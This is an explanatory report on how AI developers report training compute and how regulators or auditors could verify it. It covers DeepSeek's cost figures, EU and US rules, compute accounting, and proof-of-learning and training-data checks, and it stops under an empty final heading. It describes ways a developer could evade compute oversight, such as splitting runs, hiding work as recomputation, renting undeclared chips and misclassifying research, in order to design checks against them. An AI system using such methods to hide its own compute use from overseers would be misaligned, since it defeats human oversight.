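A figure for the final run is correct under the published definitions of training compute, which exclude failed runs, but that run can account for a small part of what the developer spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They put the shares at 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The final run's share of FLOP is probably larger than its share of spending, because chips tend to run less efficiently during experiments than during a final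 run.

Readers can't correct for this with a standard multiplier. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found that developing one series of models had about half the environmental impact of training them, so the whole project came to about 1.5 times the final runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the same ratio at about five for a more complex series, and attributes the growth to the number of stages after pre-training, each of which needs its own experiments. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training took less than 4% of the project's compute. Failed experiments made up only 10% of the compute, since the team discarded 42% of its runs but stopped most of those early.

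It can even be unclear which compute belongs to the final run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version with four different learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the parameters). Each trial ran for 36 hours on 256 chips, for a total of 36,864 chip-hours. If the released model came from one trial, only 9,216 of those chip-hours belong to the final run. If it is an average of models from several trials, the chip-hours from all of those trials count.

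Dollar figures introduce a different uncertainty, the price of a chip-hour. To convert between dollars and FLOP, Denain and Wu assume that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that pre-training utilization is 15% to 35%. With those ranges and the H800's 16-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3's published cost of $5.576 million could correspond to between 1.0 × 10^24 and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, so readers don't have to guess the price, but many developers mention only a rough cost.

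An upper limit, such as Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, can be enough to establish whether those models crossed the American threshold, provided the developer used the legal definition. But a forecaster can learn very little from it about how fast compute is growing.

The row on combined models differs from the others because the low figure would follow Erben and colleagues' counting rule. A developer could apply that rule openly and still report only a tenth of the compute used to produce the model.

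### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known disclosure of this kind is the cost of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down as follows.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

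The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what the chip-hours would have cost on the market and not a record of what DeepSeek paid. At $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, the same work would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek added that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters.)

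Much of the commentary omitted that qualification. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) presented the $5.6 million as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compared it with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4 without explaining what either figure covered. Some people attributed the number to the wrong model. In a Fortune article (2025), the investor Gavin Baker called a $6 million price tag for R1 "wildly misleading" and pointed to the exclusion in DeepSeek's paper.

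Some critics of the $6 million headline overcorrected. Patel and colleagues called it wrong, compared the figure to one line in a bill of materials, and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. They also said the $6 million covered only pre-training, although it includes the two later stages. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek shared about 50,000 chips with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, for trading, research and serving customers. V3 trained on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. Adding the purchase price of the servers to a market rent would also count some costs twice, because the rent normally covers part of the owner's hardware and running costs.

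Amodei objected to comparing the cost of one DeepSeek run with the billions that American companies spend in total. He heads a competitor and advocates export controls, so he had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but he accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument. He compared it with the "few $10M's" that Anthropic had spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost about five times as much.

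The source of the cost figure also caused confusion later. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker's assessment of a sentence about V3's cost. The fact-checker correctly noted that the sentence gave the chip-hours as 2,788 million instead of 2.788 million, but it wrongly described the $5.6 million as a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper had not reported. A human annotator had marked the sentence as correct, but the final judgment sided with the fact-checker and did not mention its mistake about the cost.

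Readers are mostly to blame for the comparisons, since the exclusion comes directly after the total in the text. But DeepSeek made the misreading easier. Its abstract gives the chip-hours for the model's "full training" without qualification, and the caption of its cost table mentions the assumed rent but not the excluded research.

The disclosure's more serious fault is that DeepSeek named the excluded work without giving even a rough amount. If its final run took the same share of spending as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would have cost $25–58 million. That range is only illustrative, but a single number from DeepSeek for development chip-hours would have made both the fiftyfold comparison and the $1.6 billion figure much harder to defend. The table also has no line for the R1-series model used as a teacher in V3's post-training.

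Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs and thought the training run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

### The same mistake with R1

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, in material accompanying a peer-reviewed version of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a preliminary version called R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, that R1 took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and that creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour.

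CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for American rivals. But R1 is a further-trained version of V3's base model, and including V3's cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, twenty times as much. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained this in the text, but its subheading gave the cost of the "market-shaking" model as $300,000.

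The late disclosure also allowed a rare check of outside estimates. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, which is 3.4 times the actual cost if DeepSeek's figures are right. It had estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero alone, but 512 H800s running for 198 hours can perform at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI had taken the number of answers per training step from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that this was its least certain input. Erben and colleagues' estimate that the later stages took about 20% of R1's compute now looks too high as well, since by DeepSeek's count those stages took 5% of the chip-hours.

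### Countermeasures and their limits

Erben and colleagues propose requiring both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate, which lets outsiders catch a developer that changes only one figure. They can't catch a developer that changes the figures in proportion, because the checks compare ratios. For example, doubling both the tokens and the chip-hours leaves the implied utilization unchanged. The table compares DeepSeek-V3's published pre-training figures with an invented case in which the true amounts were twice as large.

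| | Published | If the truth were double |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 29.6 trillion |
| H800-hours | 2.664 million | 5.328 million |
| Parameter-based estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours per trillion tokens | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Implied utilization, 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Length of the run on 2,048 chips | 54 days | 108 days |

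The two columns are equally consistent, so arithmetic can't show which is true. Adding more fields doesn't help if the developer supplies all of them, since it can choose values that match. The only difference someone outside DeepSeek might have noticed is the length of the run or, if the run took the same time, the number of chips. A verifier therefore needs at least one figure that the developer didn't supply, such as a meter reading or a cloud bill for those chips alone.

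If every developer has to use the same definition of training compute, nobody can quietly switch from reporting cumulative compute to reporting only the final pre-training run. However, Erben and colleagues warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to design models that comply technically while defeating the definition's purpose. For instance, a rule that counts only the largest component rewards building models from many components. The regulator can revise the rule, but figures from before and after the change are then no longer comparable.

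A developer could also state its plan before the run. The EU AI Act requires a provider to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that a provider usually knows this shortly before pre-training begins (from a few days to four weeks before, depending on the passage of their study). They propose that the provider report the chips assigned to each stage, the expected utilization, the dataset size, and the shortest and longest planned duration, then report again when training ends and when the model is final.

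Suppose the hypothetical laboratory with 30,000 H100s had announced a run of 40 to 50 days at 35–45% utilization. That plan implies 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If the laboratory later reported half its actual tokens and training days, and a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimates based on tokens and on training days would still agree with each other but not with the plan, and the regulator could ask why.

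Plans often change for honest reasons, so a mismatch proves nothing by itself. A cautious developer might also announce ranges too wide to be useful. With 20 to 60 days and 20–60% utilization, the highest compute total is nine times the lowest. A developer that intends to lie can submit a false plan, although it has to decide to lie before it knows how the run will go. And some companies may replace separate runs with continuous training, which would leave no obvious date for submitting a plan.

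Regulators could also investigate models that perform better than their reported compute would suggest, but this can cast suspicion on accurate reports. According to Epoch AI, people doubted DeepSeek-V3's reported 3 × 10^24 FLOP partly because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and scored clearly lower. Epoch AI attributed the difference to DeepSeek's better design. An investigation would have been reasonable, but the suspicion was probably unfounded.

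In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that understated its compute by a factor of four would look about a year ahead of its competitors in efficiency, which is unusual but possible. He also wrote that companies occasionally find a single improvement that makes training ten times as efficient. Performance can therefore help a regulator decide whom to question first, but only a very large understatement would stand out clearly. Performance is even less useful for detecting inflated figures, because a model that performs poorly for its stated compute may have been badly trained.

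None of these measures deters lying unless there is a penalty. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their compute allocation where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures. They would also have companies explicitly deny certain practices, such as running undeclared work on outside chips, so that a company doing this would have to make a false statement rather than just omit it. Dean and Larsen expect directors to check such statements carefully before signing, but concede that executives could still lie and that staff could hide work from their own leadership.

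### What developers have reason to keep back

Companies also omit details for ordinary commercial reasons. Developers may want to keep a model's architecture, dataset size and hardware utilization confidential, though Erben and colleagues consider utilization less sensitive than the other two. A rival that knew all three could work out how large a model to build and how far behind its own engineers were.

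Denain and Wu's results help explain why companies guard these details. If most of the compute goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip much of the search and reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy almost immediately any improvement that DeepSeek published. In the article where he examined DeepSeek's costs, Amodei gave a rough cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined to give an exact one.

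A company's accounts can also be incomplete even when it isn't hiding anything. Z.ai's stock-market filing reports what it paid other companies for research compute but doesn't separately list the cost of its own hardware. Its total spending on research compute was therefore probably higher than the reported amount, and the share that went to final training runs was probably lower than Denain and Wu's figure of 12.3%.

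An incomplete disclosure is not by itself evidence of deceit. Patel and colleagues thought that the omission of R1's compute figure was "not an accident" and that publishing it would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit. The figure DeepSeek eventually published was for 512 chips, a quarter of the number it had already disclosed for V3. This doesn't support the accusation, though it can't rule out hidden chips because the figure also comes from DeepSeek.

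Trade secrecy justifies some omissions much better than others. A developer may have good reason to withhold its token count from the public, though it could still show the count to an auditor in confidence. But a rival would probably gain little from learning whether a published total includes post-training or how the developer defined training compute. A verifier therefore has more reason to be suspicious when a developer publishes a figure but refuses to answer those questions.

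## Auditing confidential compute records

A developer that won't publish its token count or chip logs can still show them to a regulator or an independent auditor, who checks them in private and publishes only a conclusion. Financial audits already work this way, and investors read the auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices. An audit of training compute might conclude that a stated figure is accurate to within 5%, or that the compute used to train a model stayed below a legal threshold.

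Published figures only have to agree with each other, but an auditor can check them against the developer's internal records. The auditor can pick any day of the run and ask for that day's job scheduler entries, chip counter readings, training log and electricity use. To hide half of a run, the developer would have to alter all of these consistently for weeks, and more of its staff would have to know. But the records still come from the developer. Erben and colleagues point out that verifying a figure independently of the developer would require giving the regulator, or a third party both sides trust, access to the hardware.

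### What the European Commission can already ask for

The EU AI Act gives the Commission three ways to obtain compute records.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Which models it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will cross it, with evidence | Models that the provider itself places above the threshold |
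| Article 53 and Annex XI | Keep technical documentation, including training compute, training time, the design of the model and its training, and known or estimated energy use, and hand it over on request | General-purpose models on either side of the threshold |
| Article 91 | Supply further documents and information on request | Any general-purpose model the Commission is examining |

Article 53 is the most useful of these against under-reporting. A provider that understates its compute to stay below the threshold won't send a notification, but it still has to keep the documentation. If the Commission finds that the true figure is above the threshold, it can on its own initiative classify the model as one with systemic risk.

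Annex XI does not list chip type, number of chips or utilization among the required disclosures, though it does require "other relevant details". To work out the number of chips from the energy use and training time, the Commission would also need to know the chip type, and the energy figure would have to come from a meter.

In its guidelines, the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough for most models but not for those near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a provider estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the pre-training figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the true amount could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 and the estimate would still meet the standard. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true amount could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission would then need the underlying records, which can reduce the error to a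 few percent.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers keep five kinds of record. They don't say how a regulator should test each one, so the second column below suggests evidence an auditor could ask for.

| Record in the JRC study | Evidence to test it against |
|---|---|
| Compute capacity allocated to each training phase, with the specifications of the cluster | Job scheduler logs, purchase invoices, cloud bills |
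| Efficiency, meaning utilization as measured and as predicted from small experiments | Chip counters |
| Method of estimating compute, with its assumptions | The full calculation, including training tokens and number format |
| Training duration | Dates of the copies of the model that the software saved during the run |
| Architecture, including parameter counts and which parameters are active | The model's configuration file and weights |

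This amount of paperwork is not unusual. Meta voluntarily published two sections in its Llama 3 paper that Erben and colleagues cite as examples of the similar file a provider would send with its notification, although those sections lack a training timeline and complete information about the dataset.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but it does not appear to have published or confirmed a training-compute figure for any model. Four months after that date, developers had not reported a figure for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline. The Commission may well hold some of these figures in confidence. If so, European regulators know more than they did, but forecasters and the public have gained nothing, because they can't rely on checks that haven't been announced.

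### What the American proposals would require

The federal bills of late 2026 provide for outside checks on AI companies, mostly on the safety of their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these bills and mentions no duty to report training compute in any of them.

The closest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to keep the inputs to frontier models within "bounds". Compute is the most obvious input to limit, and a regulator would need compute records to enforce that limit. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

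Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act already included independent audits, model cards and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some companies may get auditors sooner, because the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor already working inside a company could also check its compute records if that were added to the job.

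California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act is a more direct proposal. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, among its sponsors. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. The legislature has not yet considered it.

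To produce the California reports, a company would have to keep a record of what its chips did all month. Even these reports would not state how much compute went into any particular model, but an auditor could use the underlying record to check a claim about one training run.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The California bill resembles a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a few weeks earlier. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have third-party auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see did what the company claims and that the company is using no others. Lifland wants to make a slowdown of AI development enforceable, since a company could break almost any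 restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching.

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, if any, and any further jobs that the job itself started. For jobs that serve customers, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. The company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised the customer not to retain data. That exception is necessary for privacy, but it means an auditor can't read what those jobs produced.

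The company would then convert all chip-hours into one unit, such as the equivalent in H100s, and use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen's example gives this result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the output used in training | 2% |
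| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the 66% that they give as the capabilities share before a slowdown.

A company could skew its reported compute split in its favor through the ratios it uses to convert other chips into H100s. Suppose it uses 50,000 GB200s for research and 50,000 H100s to serve customers. One GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak throughput of an H100, so by that measure research takes 71% of the compute. If the company counted each GB200 as 1.5 H100s, research would appear to take 60%. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

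About every two weeks, the company would publish its disclosure with an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from a category outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that category went into capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but half a year of samples taken every two weeks almost certainly would. Readers would still have to recognize the misclassified project from the company's own description. The sample would also miss research that the company had logged as serving customers, because it covers only this one category.

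Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They list seven possible attacks and highlight two that staff could carry out without telling an outright lie. One is to use compute outside the company, for example by having another company's models do some of the research. The other is to classify capabilities research as something else, which is easy because the category has no precise definition.

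With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen estimate that the error would be about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. The estimate rests on argument rather than a trial. The error could also be large relative to their proposed cap, which limits capabilities research to 15% of compute. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that declared 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. In the blog version of the proposal, they say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

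Leicht (2026) is more skeptical in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He writes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Dean and Larsen concede a similar weakness in their basic version, but they and Leicht differ on how far improved auditing can address it.

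The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would prefer to stop companies from using their newest models internally. Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a compute cap is about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. The choice may matter little for verification. Lifland argues that a ban on using certain models would also require accounting for all chips, since a company could run a forbidden model on hidden ones.

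The proposed log has gaps as evidence of training compute, but they would be easy to fill. For research jobs, it doesn't require the name of the model being trained, the number of tokens processed, the number format or the utilization. With those four fields, an auditor could add up the jobs that belong to one model and calculate its training compute in both of the usual ways.

### Adding up the chips

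Compute accounting means adding up the compute for all declared uses of a set of chips and comparing the sum with the total the chips could have performed. The difference is the most compute a hidden run on those chips could have used.

Over 90 days, the 30,000 H100s that the laboratory used for its 45-day training run have 30,000 × 90 × 24, or 64.8 million, chip-hours available. All the entries except the training run are invented.

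| Use over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the released model | 32.4 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 12.0 |
| Serving customers | 10.0 |
| Repairs and idle time, confirmed by power readings | 4.5 |
| **Declared total** | **58.9** |
| Available | 64.8 |
| **Unexplained** | **5.9** |

In 5.9 million chip-hours, H100s running at 74% of their 16-bit peak, the practical maximum, could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.1 × 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic. The auditor can therefore rule out a hidden run above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP on these chips in this period, but not one above the European threshold of 10^25. At a more ordinary 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a hidden run would reach only 8.4 × 10^24, so exceeding the European threshold would take unusually good engineering or 8-bit training.

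This method catches a lie that comparing the two compute estimates would miss. If the laboratory reported only half its training days and half its tokens, the training entry would fall to 16.2 million chip-hours and the unexplained part would rise to 22.1 million, a third of the total. To hide the gap, the laboratory would have to enter the missing hours under another use, and if it claimed to have spent them serving customers, the auditor could ask for those customers' bills.

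Auditors should also check the compute reported as idle, which is 7 percent of the total in Dean and Larsen's example. If the company's statement is the only evidence that chips were idle, auditors should count those hours as unexplained. Power readings help because an idle chip draws much less electricity than one in training.

Compute accounting works worst for the companies that people worry about most, because they have more chips and the same percentage of missing hours therefore hides a larger run. The next table assumes 90 days and 74% of the H100's 16-bit peak. For 8-bit training, the limits on unexplained hours would be half as high.

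| H100s | Largest hidden run if 6% is unexplained | Unexplained share must be below this to rule out 10^25 FLOP | And to rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.9% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.18% | 1.8% |

An error of 6% may be tolerable for checking how a large company divides its compute, but at a company with a million H100s it could hide a training run more than three times the American threshold. Unexplained hours also add up across quarters. A developer with 100,000 H100s and 6% of their hours unexplained every quarter could fit 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP into a year, so an auditor who clears each quarter separately could miss a year-long run.

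### How recomputation opens a gap

A developer could also hide work inside the hours it declares, so counting hours is not enough. The laboratory's training run used 40% of peak throughput. If the chips could have reached 74%, they could have performed another 3.9 × 10^25 operations in the same 32.4 million hours. Fitting a second large run into this unused capacity would be hard, but an auditor shouldn't assume it is impossible.

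The remedy is to account for operations as well as hours. The auditor takes the total from the chip counters, subtracts the operations that the declared work should have needed, and asks the developer about the rest. But an honest developer's chips may perform many more operations than it declares.

Recomputation is the main reason hardware counters can show more operations than a developer declares. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations for every six declared, or 1.33 times as many. Attention, which the usual formula omits, can raise the ratio to 1.5. For example, a model of DeepSeek-V3's design needs 250 billion operations per token by DeepSeek's count and 222 billion by the usual formula. The forward pass is a third of the work, so repeating all of it would raise the 250 billion to about 333 billion. A developer that declared 222 billion would be reporting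 honestly under the published definitions, even though the counters would show 1.5 times as many.

Training with frozen parameters can produce the same ratio without any contribution from attention. When the software passes the error back through a frozen parameter, recomputation raises the count for that parameter from four operations per token to six.

The laboratory declared 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so with a gap of 1.5 times the counters would show 7.0 × 10^25. The difference of 2.3 × 10^25 is more than twice the European threshold. It could come from recomputation and attention or from a second model, and a developer hiding a second model would attribute it to recomputation.

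The auditor has some ways to tell them apart. Recomputation is a setting in the training code, so the auditor can calculate how many extra operations it should cause and compare that with the counters. The extra work should also be a steady proportion of every batch, unless the developer changed the setting or the length of the texts. If the developer declared recomputation separately, as in the form for Model X, the auditor would start with a number to test. But to confirm that the chips ran the code, the auditor would have to repeat part of the run or measure the chips directly.

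### Claims that no larger run took place

A developer may want to claim that none of its models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, or that it has kept to an agreed limit. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models was a weaker claim, since it covered only most of them. To confirm such a claim, an auditor has to examine the runs the developer discloses and also know that the list of chips is complete, that little time on them is unexplained, and that the developer has not presented one large run as several small ones.

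The list of chips is hard to audit because a company can rent chips from others. An auditor could look for payments to cloud companies, but the payments may be small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, costs about $7 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a hidden run at that threshold would be about 0.14% of that spending. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the American threshold would cost $70 million, or 1.4%, which is harder to overlook. Payment records also won't show chips that a partner company lends for free.

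Splitting a training run is fairly easy. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights, and continue from them in three more runs of the same size. Each run would be well below the American threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it. The auditor can add the runs up only if the records show which weights each one started from, and Dean and Larsen's log doesn't require that for research jobs. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied how developers might split or modify their work to avoid regulation, and concluded that detection is probably feasible under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. That helps more with rented chips than with a developer's own data centers, where the developer keeps the records. Sensors could eventually reduce reliance on those records. In *Verifying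 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected hidden training from the electric current a chip drew.

If the accounts balance well enough, the auditor can publish a conclusion that reveals almost nothing about the model. For the invented laboratory it might read:

> We compared job scheduler records, chip counters, power readings and supplier invoices for 30,000 H100s over 90 days. The stated training compute of 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP is within 5% of our calculation. Declared uses account for 58.9 million of 64.8 million chip-hours, and the counters match the operations declared for those hours. An undeclared run in the remaining hours could have used at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. We found no payments for other chips. We did not examine earlier periods.

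A statement like this gives readers the size of the largest run the auditor could have missed. If the auditor wrote only that the company "complied", readers couldn't tell whether the unexplained hours were enough for only a small experiment or for a new frontier model.

The accounts will sometimes fail to balance for innocent reasons, such as a broken logging service or a rack counted twice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, recommends testing a verification system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like. The two sides should also agree in advance on how far the verifier may investigate when something looks wrong, with each step disclosing more until they can tell whether the cause was technical error or malice. For a compute audit, the developer might first supply the logs for the missing hours, then let the auditor interview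 the staff who ran the jobs, and finally open the data center for inspection. Without such an agreement, a developer could deflect every awkward question by saying the details are confidential.

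## Proving a training run by replaying or cryptographically checking it

An auditor who compares logs still depends on records that the developer's own systems produced. Training is repeatable in principle, so an auditor can instead check the training itself. Each update should produce the same new weights if it is repeated with the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same random choices. If the developer saves the weights at intervals, the auditor can pick an interval, repeat its updates and compare the result with the next saved copy.

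The developer has to commit to its records before it knows which parts the verifier will check. It can do this without revealing a file's contents by publishing the file's hash, a short string calculated from the file. Altering even one bit of the file would completely change the hash. The developer needs to commit to the data order, the saved weights and the random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's random choices), and the last saved weights have to match the released model.

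A verifier can then calculate training compute by multiplying the number of updates by the operations in each. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory trained its model, which has 300 billion active parameters, on batches of 16 million tokens. Each update took 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7, or 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP. A verifier who is satisfied that the run had 1.625 million such updates can conclude that it took 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, without knowing the chip-hours or the utilization.

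### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method designed for two uses other than verifying compute claims: settling disputes in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model, and checking work that a company hands to untrusted computers. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the data in each batch, hashes of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts these records so that only the verifier can read them, then signs and timestamps them.

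The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, these should look like random draws from the declared distribution. The statistical test for this is sensitive. One of the study's two models failed it after about seven updates, and the other after one. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to random initial weights. This chain would help check cumulative training compute, because earlier training also counts under the European Commission's rule on reused weights.

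The verifier then reruns the training intervals in which the weights changed most and accepts the record if each result is within a set distance of the saved weights. It checks the largest changes because a forger who skipped most of the training would have to jump from one set of weights to another.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on two small image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 updates. They measured error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, the error was about 0.001 when they repeated single updates but about 0.95 when they repeated the whole run, even with the same starting weights and data order. The full repeat therefore ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would, so the verifier has to check short intervals. Saving the weights about once per pass through the data, which many developers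 already do, was often enough to keep the error well below the distance between independently trained models.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later showed that attackers could forge the proofs of early schemes. Proof-of-learning is also meant to stop people from overstating how much work they did. The more worrying lie is understating it, which a developer might do to appear to stay below a legal threshold.

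### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents methods intended to detect both kinds of lie. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and saved weights.

The developer derives the transcript's random seed by hashing every item in the dataset, then hashing the results together with a random number of its own. The seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, so changing one item would change both. This makes it very hard to train a model first and then invent a different dataset that appears to lead to the same final weights.

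The verifier next tests whether the model briefly memorized each part of the data. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a sample of texts, the verifier subtracts the model's loss (its prediction error) on each text from its average loss on unseen texts. In an honest transcript, the difference jumps in the first copy of the weights saved after the model trained on that text. The test needs only forward passes, so it takes much less computation than repeating the training. The verifier repeats only the training segments that look suspicious, plus some chosen at random.

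Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving the weights every 1,000 updates. They also examined published copies of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The table shows the results of the checks on four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | Memorization test | Other evidence |
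|---|---|---|
| Joins two runs and omits the start of one | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | Weights jump at the join |
| Fills a gap with invented weights | No sign of the data supposedly just used | Replay would fail |
| Claims data the model never trained on | Gives a close upper limit on the missing share | Replay would fail |
| Hides extra data | No sign | Weights change unusually much, and replay gives a different result |

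The last two rows correspond to overstated and understated compute. The memorization test works for overstatement but not for understatement, because the verifier can't test whether the model remembers texts the verifier doesn't have. Replay can detect understatement if the extra data is spread through the run, since almost any segment would then reveal it. A modest amount hidden in a few segments would probably escape detection, but it would add little compute, so it matters mainly for a model just below a threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

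The study's best-known result is that verification can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. That figure covers the seed check and a memorization test on 1% of the data, but not replay. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1.3% would be about 400,000 H100-hours, or $800,000 at $2 per hour. The evidence comes from far smaller models, though. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a six-millionth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Encouragingly, memorization was clearer in the larger Pythia models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

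Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a first proposal, without a proof of security. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run, so nobody can hash the data in advance. The verifier also needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

### Why replays give different numbers

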